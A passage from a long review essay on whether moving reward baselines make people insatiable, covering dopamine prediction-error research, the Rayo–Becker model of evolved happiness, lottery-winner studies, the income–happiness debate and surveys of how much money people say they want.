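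Even an animal that did want larger and larger errors might reach a limit. In the experiments reported in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, two monkeys received twelve different amounts of juice, from 0.1 to 1.2 millilitres, at unpredictable moments. The responses of 37 neurons followed the value the monkeys placed on each amount, not its volume. The value monkeys place on juice often rises more slowly at larger amounts, and if that value has a maximum, the error does too. Suppose no amount of juice is worth more than 1 to a monkey, and it has come to predict a value of 0.99. Then no amount can produce an error above 0.01.

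The bounded agent in the worked example had no such limit, because its ceiling applied to the gap between outcome and baseline, and a better outcome could reopen that gap after the baseline caught up. In the monkey, the ceiling applies to the reward before the brain subtracts the prediction, so if a larger reward is worth little more than a smaller one, a moving baseline can't change that. The recordings don't show where the ceiling is, or whether it would move if a monkey received large rewards for years.

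Schultz's theory is still a plausible explanation of how animals find the best reward available, but it is much weaker evidence that they will be dissatisfied once they have found it.

### Happiness, wanting and liking

Schultz's argument also draws on feelings, since he thinks we are rarely satisfied with what we have. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested how happiness responds to expectations and prediction errors. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them choose 150 times between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment.

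By the end, the average participant had £28.51, but average happiness had fallen from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Happiness depended on recent events. It rose with the certain amounts and the expected value of the gambles that participants chose and, more strongly, with the prediction errors from the gambles' outcomes. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2. The effect of an event faded by about 40% with each further choice, so a pound won five choices earlier had 8% of the effect of a pound just won.

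The researchers then put a shorter version of the task into a smartphone game, which 18,420 people played. Earnings again rose but happiness didn't. In a separate laboratory experiment, the screen always displayed how much participants had earned. Changes in happiness were then more closely related to earnings, but the results of the last ten choices were enough to explain the link.

The baseline in the experiment was the average result of the gamble on the screen, so it did not follow people's winnings. A gamble between £0 and £2 had an expected value of £1 whether the player had been winning or losing. Happiness still failed to accumulate, as it would on a hedonic treadmill, because the effects of past events faded. Rutledge and colleagues suggested that in a changing environment people would also update their expectations, which would be consistent with the treadmill, but they did not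 test this.

They also didn't test whether people pursue the errors that make them happy. Participants couldn't learn anything from the errors in the task that would help with later choices. In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, was related to later happiness, but a test of whether this activity accounted for the link between events and happiness found no significant effect. The researchers also cited evidence that a drug that boosts dopamine doesn't improve healthy volunteers' mood.

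That last result agrees with work on the difference between wanting and liking, much of it by Kent Berridge, whose rats ate more without seeming to enjoy the food more. Berridge and his collaborator Terry Robinson recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they, like most researchers in the 1980s, believed dopamine produced pleasure. They changed their minds partly because of experiments that measured rats' immediate reactions to tastes. The older theory also made the strange prediction that if repeated drug use made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicts would enjoy each dose more and be able to manage with less.

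Raising dopamine also makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, again without reliably changing how much they like it, according to the studies reviewed in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*. Blocking dopamine makes rats less willing to work. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* similarly reports that when researchers used drugs or diet to reduce the effect of dopamine in humans, people rated food, cocaine or heroin just as pleasant but said they wanted less of it.

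This partly supports the insatiable reading, since wanting can continue after pleasure has stopped growing. A person could therefore keep pursuing something that no longer makes her happier, without being mistaken about how it will feel. But dopamine-dependent wanting is usually a short-lived response to a cue, such as the smell of a bakery. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes it from cognitive wanting, which involves expectations about what an action will achieve and depends less on dopamine. Someone who spends five years working towards a bigger house presumably needs a good deal of cognitive wanting, so we can't learn much from experiments on cravings about whether she will want an even bigger one afterwards.

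### The two baselines together

Keramati and Gutkin's model contains both baselines. Reward is the reduction in drive, and the learner compares that reward with the one it predicted. Suppose the animal is again 10 units short of energy and has learned to predict a reward of 36 from the first portion. When it eats that portion, the error is zero, but it still has reason to eat because the food reduces its drive. If it unexpectedly gets a double portion, the reward is 64 and the error is 28, so it learns to come back to the same place. Once it has reached its set point, a further portion has a reward of −4. Low expectations could at most make that portion less bad than predicted, which wouldn't give the animal a reason to eat it.

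*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this approach to dopamine responses that depend on an animal's appetite for salt. The paper argues that most theories of reward learning leave out where the reward comes from, although the value of a nutrient should depend on how badly the body needs it.

Predictions can even help an animal stay near a fixed set point. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the animals learned to start warming themselves at the cue. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals were still defending the same temperature, even though their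 expectations had changed.

Meals also show how an agent can have enough of one thing and still want another. Someone who doesn't want any more of the main course will often still want dessert. Psychologists call this sensory-specific satiety. A food becomes less appealing as a person eats it, while foods she hasn't eaten lose much less of their appeal. Keramati and Gutkin's formula produces a similar effect if the foods meet different needs. Suppose she has enough energy but is 6 units short of some other nutrient. Another portion of the main course then has a reward of about −0.2, while a dish that supplies 2 units of the missing nutrient, and no extra energy, has a reward of 20. Different needs can't fully explain sensory-specific satiety, though, because a food can lose its appeal within minutes, long before the body has digested much of it.

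People tend to eat more when they have a variety of foods, so having had enough of one food is a poor guide to when they will stop eating. The meal still ends, because all the dishes fill the same limited capacity. The satiable reading is therefore right about hunger, even in an animal whose dopamine neurons compare every reward with a moving prediction. The insatiable reading could still be right about goods that meet no bodily need, if their value keeps rising with the amount and nothing like a full stomach limits them. The agent would then keep going more because the reward has no limit than because the baseline moves.

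## Why evolution might favour a moving baseline: the Rayo and Becker model

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) argued that feelings that wear off are a good way to guide an animal's choices. They treat happiness as an instrument for ranking actions and conclude that it works best with a moving baseline. They had already set out the mathematics in a working draft of the same title (Rayo and Becker, 2005).

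Rayo and Becker use the example of someone gathering fruit. Natural selection couldn't have given her instructions for every tree and danger, because these change too quickly, but she can see them for herself. It could have given her feelings that respond to results. Rayo and Becker compare this to a company owner who can't watch a manager work and so pays a bonus that depends on results. The owner stands for natural selection and wants as much fruit as possible, which is shorthand for saying that people whose feelings led them to gather more had more descendants. Fruit stands for everything that helped hunter-gatherers reproduce, including health, wealth, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

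### A signal with a limited range

Two limits make the design difficult. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, presumably because a brain has only so many neurons, and Rayo and Becker set these at 1 and 0. The gatherer also can't rank two actions if the happiness she expects from them is too similar, so she picks between them at random.

Both limits are plausible. The economists Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite studies in which researchers electrically stimulated the brain's pleasure centres. Beyond a certain strength, more stimulation did not make the neurons fire faster. For the second limit, Rayo and Becker point to an experiment in which people judged which of two weights was heavier. The more similar the weights were, the closer the answers came to guesswork.

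The two limits cause a problem only together. If happiness had no maximum, it could rise so steeply with each piece of fruit that the gatherer would feel every difference. If the gatherer could feel any difference in happiness, however small, then any scale on which more fruit felt better would work, even a very compressed one.

Someone using a voltmeter faces a similar problem. She first has to guess the range in which the unknown voltage lies (Robson and Robalino, 2025, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*). If she sets the range too high, the needle may not move, and if she sets it too low, the needle hits the stop at the top. Rayo and Becker also use the example of the eye, which opens its pupil in the dark so that it can still tell lighter things from darker ones.

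### Where the signal should be steep

Suppose the gatherer can take either of two routes. The better one yields 11 kilos of fruit on average and the worse one 10, but luck makes each yield vary around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kilos. She can't detect a difference in expected happiness of 0.1 or less. If her happiness rises in a straight line from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 20 kilos, her expected happiness is 0.55 on the better route and 0.50 on the worse one, so she can't tell which is better.

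Rayo and Becker look for the signal that separates the two as widely as possible. If V(y) is the happiness that a result y produces, the difference in expected happiness is the sum, over all possible results, of

V(y) × [probability of y on the better route − probability of y on the worse route]

This sum is largest if V is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Results above 10.5 kilos are more likely on the better route, and results below 10.5 are more likely on the worse one. The best signal therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at 10.5, and expected happiness is the chance of reaching that baseline.

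| Baseline | Chance of happiness, better route | Chance of happiness, worse route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (5 kilos) | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 points |
| Too high (16 kilos) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.5 points |
| Correct (10.5 kilos) | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points |

With a baseline of 5 she is nearly always happy, and with a baseline of 16 she almost never is, so in both cases she can't notice a difference between the routes. With the correct baseline, the difference is about four times as large as on the straight scale. In the full model she chooses from a continuous range of actions, and as her sensitivity improves, the ideal baseline approaches the average result of the best action, which here would be 11.

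The argument doesn't depend on happiness being all-or-nothing, which sounds unrealistic. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose that some middling level of happiness is healthiest for the body and that departures from it are harmful. Depending on how the harm grows with the size of the departure, the jump can become an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the baseline.

### Why the baseline should follow past results and other people

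Suppose better weather raises the yields of the two routes to 21 and 20 kilos. If the baseline stayed at 10.5, the gatherer would be happy practically every day on either route and could not choose between them. The baseline has to rise to 20.5 for her to tell them apart. Once it does, her happiness returns to its earlier average, and the better route again makes her happy 60% of the time.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the ideal baseline is the best available forecast of what the agent will get if she chooses well. How closely it should follow her past results depends on how well they predict future ones. If each change in conditions lasts until the next one, the best forecast is her last result, so the adaptation rate is 1. If conditions depend on a longer history, the forecast is a weighted average of past results, and she adapts more slowly. But if good and bad years follow each other at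 random, last year's harvest doesn't help predict this year's, and the baseline shouldn't move.

If an agent always chooses well, its results will differ from this forecast only by luck. Rayo and Becker note that in many languages the word for happiness is closely linked to luck or fortune.

Other people's results improve the forecast too. A good season fills everyone's baskets, so by comparing her harvest with the average, the gatherer can separate the effect of her choices from the effect of the weather. Companies do the same when they pay employees according to how they perform relative to their colleagues. If conditions also persist from one season to the next, the ideal baseline in the simplest case is

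her own last result + the change in the others' average since then

Suppose everyone has been getting 10 kilos, and the others' average then rises permanently to 14 while she stays at 10. Her baseline rises to 14 and she is disappointed. The next season, the others' average doesn't change, so her baseline returns to 10 and she is used to having less than her neighbours.

### Bounded happiness and endless striving

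The gatherer's happiness never exceeds 1, but she always has a reason to seek more. Once her baseline has caught up with the better weather, choosing the right route again raises her chance of happiness by 20 points, just as it did when she had half as much fruit. The two readings are compatible because she is satiable in how good any outcome can feel to her but insatiable in her choices. Rayo and Becker add a reason why natural selection might have combined a ceiling on happiness with a moving baseline, as in the worked example.

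In the model, no amount of output is enough because the model assumes that more output always means more descendants. This isn't true of food at a single meal, for example, and a signal suited to a quantity with a healthy range would peak inside that range. The model therefore doesn't prove that people want more of everything. It also doesn't imply that the gatherer will work ever longer hours, because choosing the better route takes no extra effort, and if exhaustion harmed her health, that would count as lower output.

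The ceiling doesn't always make her cautious, either. With a baseline of 10.5, getting 9 kilos for certain is worth nothing to her, while a one-in-five chance of 30 kilos is worth 0.2, so she would take the gamble even though it yields only 6 kilos on average. If she could be certain of 11 kilos, no prize would be large enough to tempt her to gamble. Rayo and Becker's agent never faces this choice, because they assume that luck affects all actions equally. But the example shows that a bounded valuation may discourage long shots only while the agent expects to reach its baseline without them.

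### Does the agent have to be naive?

Rayo and Becker's agent cares only about its present happiness. If it foresaw that good results would raise its baseline, it might hold back to keep the baseline low. Suppose the gatherer's baseline is always her last result, and she discounts the next period's happiness by a factor of 0.9. Taking the worse route once lowers her chance of happiness by 19 percentage points now and raises it by 19 points next time. The later gain is worth only 17 points today, so holding back leaves her worse off. In general, holding back is worthwhile only if the weights of past results in the baseline, each discounted for delay, add up to more than 1.

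But with foresight, the better route is ahead by only 2 points, which is too little for her to notice, and a moving baseline was supposed to prevent this. Rayo and Becker mention a baseline that would avoid the problem by following what she could have got instead of what she did get. If she took the worse route on purpose, she would know that conditions hadn't changed, so her expectations wouldn't fall and she would gain nothing by holding back.

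Choices with lasting effects create a harder problem. Psychologists distinguish between decision utility, the value that guides a choice, and experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows it. Robson and Robalino describe a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman in which students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with their lives, although the Michigan students had expected those in Los Angeles to be considerably more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman took this to mean that someone might move to California in the mistaken belief that they would be more satisfied there.

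Robson and Samuelson argued that natural selection could favour this kind of error. In their model, a person makes one choice, sees the result, and then makes another. The baseline has to adjust to what the first result has made possible if it is to guide the second choice well. Suppose a family can stay in a valley that yields 10 kilos a day or move to one that yields 20. Wherever they live, their baseline will adjust to that valley and they will be happy about half the time. If they foresaw this, they would have no reason to move. Robson and Samuelson (2009) used this simpler version of the argument in an earlier draft. In the published model, foresighted people may still have some reason to choose well the first time, but they ignore the lasting benefit of the first result itself. Robson and Samuelson conclude that "Making agents naive increases their fitness", where fitness means reproductive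 success.

Robson and Robalino therefore see nothing suboptimal in the Michigan students' forecast, since decision utility leads to the best choice about moving and experienced utility leads to the best choices after the move. But "best" here means best for reproduction. Ancestors who made themselves worse off by chasing gains that didn't last, as the naive agent did in the worked example, could still have left more descendants.

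Foresight removes the family's reason to move only because their baseline adjusts completely before they can enjoy the new valley. If it lagged, as in the worked example, they could expect a few good years and would have some reason to move. Robson and Robalino also describe agents that correctly foresee how their standards will adapt, and that prefer a rising income because it keeps them ahead of those standards. A moving baseline can motivate agents that foresee its movement, although naive agents have a stronger incentive to make investments that pay off slowly.

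### Tests and objections

Robson and Robalino show that a very simple rule can be enough to find the ideal baseline, even if the task seems to require more statistics than a brain could do. Suppose an agent can tell only whether a result is above or below a single threshold, which moves up slightly after each result above it and down slightly after each result below it. The threshold settles near the median, where results above and below are equally common. An agent comparing two random results then picks the worse one 25% of the time. If only one result in ten exceeded the threshold, it would pick the worse one 41% of the time. They also simulated an agent with nine thresholds. When its results improved permanently, its average satisfaction rose sharply and then fell back to its original level.

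Rayo and Becker's theory also makes a prediction about envy that could prove false. In their model, people get used to their neighbours' success at exactly the same rate as their own. They argue that if income matters mainly by comparison with other people's, and people also get used to their own, a general rise in income would eventually make everyone less happy unless people also got used to what others have. This is a reason to include adaptation to others' success in the model, but it doesn't directly test whether people adapt to both at the same rate.

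The model also predicts that an outcome will affect happiness only if it is better or worse than expected. The gambling experiments by Rutledge and colleagues only partly support this, because guaranteed amounts of money also made people happier. But the offers changed from one choice to the next, so a good offer may have been a pleasant surprise.

The blogger Jason Collins (2013), in *The evolution of happiness*, objected to describing natural selection as an employer designing a bonus. He wrote that evolutionary biologists generally don't use this approach, and he doubted that it was worth the added complication. His criticism barely weakens the conclusion, because Rayo and Becker also state their central idea without the metaphor. They argue that descendants could evolve a wider range of feelings or make better use of the existing range, and that if a wider range has drawbacks, selection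 will favour better use.

Collins also questioned the evidence from the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people within a country tend to be happier although happiness rises little as the whole country grows richer. Rayo and Becker's model fits this paradox, but Collins noted recent arguments that the paradox is an artefact of measuring happiness on a scale with a maximum, and thought the model might need adjusting. If reported happiness stops rising because people have reached the top of the scale, that would not be evidence for a moving baseline.

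It is also uncertain whether the signal in the model is happiness. Robson and Robalino find the evidence that an adapting signal guides choices compelling, but they are more tentative about equating that signal with pleasure. If wanting and pleasure are separate, as Berridge's experiments on rats suggest, the argument for a moving baseline applies to whichever one ranks actions. If that is wanting, someone's pleasure in a new house could last for decades while her wish for a better one returned within a year.

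## Lottery winners: whether gains wear off and whether people then strive for more

The argument that people are on a hedonic treadmill has two steps, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that people's satisfaction with a gain fades, and the second is that the fading makes them seek another gain.

Lotteries help to test whether gains wear off and whether people then strive for more, because chance decides who gets the money. High earners also differ from low earners in health, education and ambition, any of which might explain why they are more satisfied or work longer hours.

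### Whether satisfaction fades

Philip Brickman, one of the two psychologists who coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill", published the best-known early test of the idea in 1978 with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through phone books. The winners did not rate their past, present or expected future happiness significantly higher than the others did. Psychologists often cite the study as evidence that people get used even to a fortune.

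With only 22 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the result into units comparable with later work. For the average prize, worth about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, its figures imply that the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier, with a margin of error of about 0.58 either way. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The true difference could have been as high as 0.7 standard deviations, which in that paper's own sample would be more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

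A single comparison also can't show whether the winners' happiness had risen and then fallen back, or had never risen. Some gains clearly last. A chapter from Replication Index (2026) gives the example of couples who stay happy together for fifty years or more, which adaptation theory fails to explain.

Lindqvist and colleagues had a far larger sample. In 2016 Statistics Sweden sent a questionnaire to about 4,800 lottery players, and 69% of them answered. The draws had taken place 5 to 22 years earlier, and the respondents had won $277 million in total. The letter did not mention lotteries, to avoid influencing the answers.

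The researchers compared only people whose prizes differed by chance. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month but didn't win a large prize. In the other two, they compared people who won different amounts in the same year under the same rules. They published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, so they couldn't pick whichever method gave the most striking result.

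| Measure | Effect of a $100,000 prize, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

An effect of 0.037 on life satisfaction is about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is small, but $100,000 spread over 20 years provides only about $6,000 a year, and the median household in the sample had a disposable income of $47,000 before the draw. The effect is about as large as one would expect from comparing the life satisfaction of richer and poorer Swedes.

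The effect also showed no sign of wearing off. Among people whose draw took place at least 11 years before the survey, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations, somewhat more than in the whole sample. But under the baseline rule from the worked example, less than 0.1% of the effect would be left after 11 years at an adaptation rate of one half per year, which would fit the German findings on job satisfaction. Even at a rate of 0.1, the effect would shrink by five-sixths between the fifth year and the twenty-second.

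Lindqvist and colleagues reject the idea that winners adapt completely. They surveyed nobody within five years of a win, so they can't rule out that a larger effect had partly faded by then. The timing of wins also wasn't random, so early and late winners may differ in other ways.

Winners' satisfaction with their personal finances did decline over time. But they gradually spend their prizes, so the effect could be smaller after 20 years because they have less money left, rather than because their baseline has risen.

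It isn't clear why the prizes had such a lasting effect when the German employees' satisfaction with a raise faded much sooner. The German survey asked about people's jobs, and an employee may soon see her new salary as what the job pays. A prize can also buy security and free time, which people may get used to more slowly than they do to a higher salary.

The estimated effect on happiness is less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. There is little evidence that the winners' mood rose at first, though it might have risen and then returned to normal. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied 223 winners in the Dutch Postcode Lottery six months after the draw and found no significant effect on happiness, although they couldn't rule out a rise of up to 0.31 standard deviations.

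In a British study, Bénédicte Apouey and Andrew Clark found higher life satisfaction two years after a win but not sooner, the opposite of what the hedonic treadmill predicts. The study was probably too small to settle the question. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that it had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect on mental health more than twenty times their own long-run estimate.

Money can improve people's judgement of their lives for well over a decade while improving their mood much less. Rayo and Becker's model could fit this finding only if the signal that adapts is mood.

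### Whether happiness levels off with income

A related dispute is over whether happiness stops rising above some income. If it did, more money would not make people who had reached that income happier, however their baselines moved.

In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers tried to reconcile two earlier studies with conflicting results. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a US survey and concluded that happiness stops rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth later used phone prompts, typically three a day, to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at that moment. In 2021 he reported that happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000.

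Much of the conflict came from the format of the questions. Kahneman and Deaton asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy during a lot of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes, and someone who already says yes cannot report that she has become happier. Collins raised the same problem about the Easterlin paradox. Killingsworth's participants used a continuous scale instead.

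When Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data, they found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at an income of about $100,000 a year. For people in the middle, each doubling of income went with about the same increase in happiness. For the happiest 30%, the increase per doubling was larger above $100,000 than below.

The relationship between income and happiness is weak. Median happiness was about five points higher out of 100 at $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly 1.2 points for each doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. If the logarithmic curve continues, an extra $10,000 is associated with about 0.3 more points for someone earning $50,000 and about 0.03 for someone earning $500,000. The curve has no ceiling, but a person who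 valued money only for its effect on her mood would soon have very little reason to seek more.

Later work has questioned whether happiness levels off at all as income rises, even among the unhappy. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at that point. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence of flattening. If it flattened anywhere, it was above $200,000, where there were few observations. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, presented a plateau at around $200,000 as real.

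Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared his earlier sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. He published the paper himself without peer review, according to Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does Indeed Bring Happiness*. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* reports no link between income and daily happiness in American and German survey data.

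None of these comparisons follows people as they become richer. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, objected that the 2023 paper nonetheless describes how more income affects unhappy people. That claim requires that income itself causes the differences and that people keep roughly the same rank in happiness as their incomes change. If their ranks change, the least happy people on $200,000 may be quite different kinds of people from the least happy on $50,000. For instance, a high income might come with stressful work that makes some formerly cheerful people miserable.

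In the Knowledge at Wharton article *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Killingsworth said that the continued rise is evidence against the worry that we are not chasing what makes us happy. The Swedish lottery gives some reason to doubt this. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the prizes into yearly income and found that the effect on happiness was about a third as large as the difference between richer and poorer people in the same sample. The other two-thirds may come from other differences between the two groups, or from happier people earning more. The researchers found no such discrepancy for life satisfaction.

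Lottery studies can't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of having more than other people, because a prize brings both. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes comparison with others as one of the standard explanations of the Easterlin paradox. If everyone in Sweden had won $100,000, the effect on life satisfaction might have been smaller.

### What winners do about work

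Lottery winners work less after winning. If the second step of the treadmill argument were right, they would instead work harder to surpass their new standard of living once they got used to it.

Cesarini, Lindqvist, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied how lottery prizes changed the earnings of Swedish players. Earnings fell immediately after a win and stayed lower. They used a model to estimate that each dollar won reduces lifetime earnings by about 17 cents for a winner aged 20 and 4 cents for a winner aged 60, who has far fewer working years left in which to cut back.

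Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) found an effect of similar size in the United States. For *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, they surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. Earnings fell by about 11 cents for each extra dollar of prize money, and by more for people between 55 and 65.

The timing of the Swedish winners' response matters most for the question about baselines. By the logic of the worked example, an agent that values every unit of gap equally should keep working as much as before after a windfall. A bounded agent with a moving baseline should work less at first, then return to its old effort as the baseline catches up. A bounded agent with a fixed baseline should work less permanently. The Swedish winners behaved most like the bounded agent with a fixed baseline, although an unbounded agent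 would also behave this way if each further unit were worth less to it than the one before.

The winners also showed little sign of the early overspending in Baucells and Sarin's example, which would have left them striving for a standard of living they could no longer afford. According to Lindqvist and colleagues' summary of research on the same players, the prize money remained detectable for well over a decade. Winners reduced their work by a similar amount whether they received a lump sum or monthly payments. They invested a substantial share of the money, often choosing low-risk bonds over shares.

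But the size of the response also counts against calling winners satiated. Suppose someone wants exactly $50,000 a year. If a prize pays her $6,000 a year, she should earn $6,000 less, a full dollar for every dollar won. Someone who wants only money, without limit, should not cut her earnings at all. The actual reductions of 4 to 17 cents per dollar won are much closer to the second case. Some winners might have liked to work less than their employers allowed, and some enjoy their jobs or their colleagues' company. Still, winners added most of the prize to what they already earned, so very few can have had all the money they wanted before the draw.

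If a winner works less, she values an hour of free time more, compared with another hour's pay, than she did before. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each gain makes people more eager for money. But she may still be striving for other things. She might spend the free hours training for a marathon, campaigning for a seat on the town council or trying to get her children into a better school, and feel as restless as ever. Her earnings would fall just as much if she spent those hours resting, so a record of earnings can't be used to tell whether she has stopped striving.

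There is little other evidence on whether winners go on to strive for more. Winners were slightly more satisfied with their spare time, though the result just fell short of statistical significance. Earlier studies of the same players found little effect on their choice of occupation, which is some evidence that they don't use the money to pursue more ambitious careers. Those studies also found little effect on winners' health or on how their children fared. But most goals that people take up in middle age don't show up in official registers, and satisfaction questionnaires don't measure what people are still trying to achieve.

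A lottery is also a poor test of Schultz's loop, in which a win should make people keener to buy lottery tickets, not to work overtime. An employee promoted for working late has had that behaviour rewarded, so she might well respond to a raise by working even later. The lottery studies are therefore the clearest evidence against the version of the treadmill in which a higher standard of living, whatever its source, makes people work for more.

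### Aspirations that rise with income

The best evidence that people keep striving comes from research on what income they consider good enough. A person's aspiration level is the lowest outcome they count as success. In *The role of income aspirations in individual happiness*, the economist Alois Stutzer (2004) used Swiss survey data in which people evaluated different income levels. People with higher incomes and people in richer communities had higher aspirations. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives.

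One would expect this if a person's baseline moved with her own past and her neighbours' fortunes. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* likewise counts rising desires as part of the treadmill, but reports that adaptation can be incomplete and that unemployment and marriage can change well-being for a long time.

This kind of survey can't easily show what causes what. A higher income may raise people's aspirations, but people with high aspirations may also choose better-paid careers and work harder in them. Income and aspirations may also both depend on something else, such as growing up in a wealthy family or living in an expensive city. Someone with a large mortgage needs a high income to get by, and her answer may reflect her bills more than her desires. Dissatisfaction could also raise aspirations, since a person who is unhappy for some unrelated reason may decide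 that more money would help.

Even if income does raise aspirations, it matters how much. Suppose a person's aspiration is always $20,000 plus 60% of what she earns.

| Income | Aspiration | Shortfall or surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $44,000 | $4,000 short |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | Exactly enough |
| $60,000 | $56,000 | $4,000 to spare |

A person can think she needs more after every raise and still have enough once she earns, say, $50,000. Her aspirations stay out of reach only if they rise at least as fast as her income, or if they start so far above it that she could never realistically earn enough to reach them. So a finding that aspirations rise with income doesn't show whether people are satiable or insatiable until someone measures how fast aspirations rise.

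Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their finances 5 to 22 years after the win than the people they were compared with. This is rough evidence that their aspirations had risen by less than their wealth. If financial satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to, a rise in aspirations equal to the prize would have left winners no more satisfied than the comparison group. Their aspirations had therefore probably risen by less, unless the satisfaction came from something other than the gap, such as no longer worrying about an unexpected bill.

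Aspirations also don't always lead to effort. A person can think that a decent income would be $10,000 higher than hers but not work more, because she would rather have the free time than the money. Asking winners about their aspirations before and after the draw would show whether money raises those aspirations, and comparing the answers with their working hours would show whether higher aspirations make people work more. Surveys of how much money people want come closer to answering the first question than the second.

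## How much money people say they want

Most people name a limited sum when researchers ask how much money they would want in an ideal life. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples from 33 countries this question to test the claim in many economics textbooks that human wants have no limit.

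### A choice between lotteries

Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", without worrying about whether they could achieve it, and considered how much money they would want in it. They then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, which all offered the same chance of winning, so they gave up nothing by choosing a bigger prize. The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the researchers used lotteries because people might otherwise have been put off by the long hours, risky investments or crime that they associate with getting rich.

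Anyone who always wants more should therefore have chosen the $100 billion. In each country, between 8% and 39% of people did. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. (This percentage is probably of the 42 samples rather than the 33 countries, since 36 out of 42 is 86% and no whole number out of 33 is.) In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. Quartz repeats the study's calculation that $1 million would give a 38-year-old who lives to 78 $25,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, $10 million would give her $250,000 a year.

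*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) describes two studies, the first with about 2,000 people and the second with nearly 6,000. In both, many people chose $1 million or $10 million and few chose $1 billion, but the numbers rose again at $100 billion. Some people seem to estimate what a very good life would cost, while others seem to take the most they can get.

| Country | Share choosing $100 billion |
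|---|---|
| Indonesia | 39% |
| United States | 32% |
| United Kingdom | Under 20% |
| Russia | 11% |
| China | 8% |

People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class, political ideology and a country's economic development made no meaningful difference. The choice was more common in countries where people put more emphasis on the group and more readily accept inequalities of power. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China has both characteristics, but few people there chose the top prize.

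Those who chose $100 billion were also more likely to say they would use the money to address social problems. But most of them would still have spent it on themselves, and they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

### What a prize of $10 million means

If people can choose any prize for free, even a tiny preference for more money is enough to make them choose the largest. An agent that values a gain of g at g/(1 + g) would take the $100 billion, although the last $99 billion would be worth almost nothing to it. So some people who chose the top prize may not have wanted wealth very much. Some may also have had a finite but expensive project in mind, such as ending malaria.

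The majority's answers are more surprising if taken literally, because they imply that anything above $10 million would be no improvement, or would even make life worse, as more food does for an animal at its set point. That is possible, since great wealth can bring unwanted attention and quarrels over inheritance. But many participants may simply have estimated what their ideal life would cost. Bain later described the question as asking how much money people would *need*, and someone who needs $10 million might still be glad to have $100 million. The lotteries were also imaginary, so participants gave up no real money by giving a modest answer.

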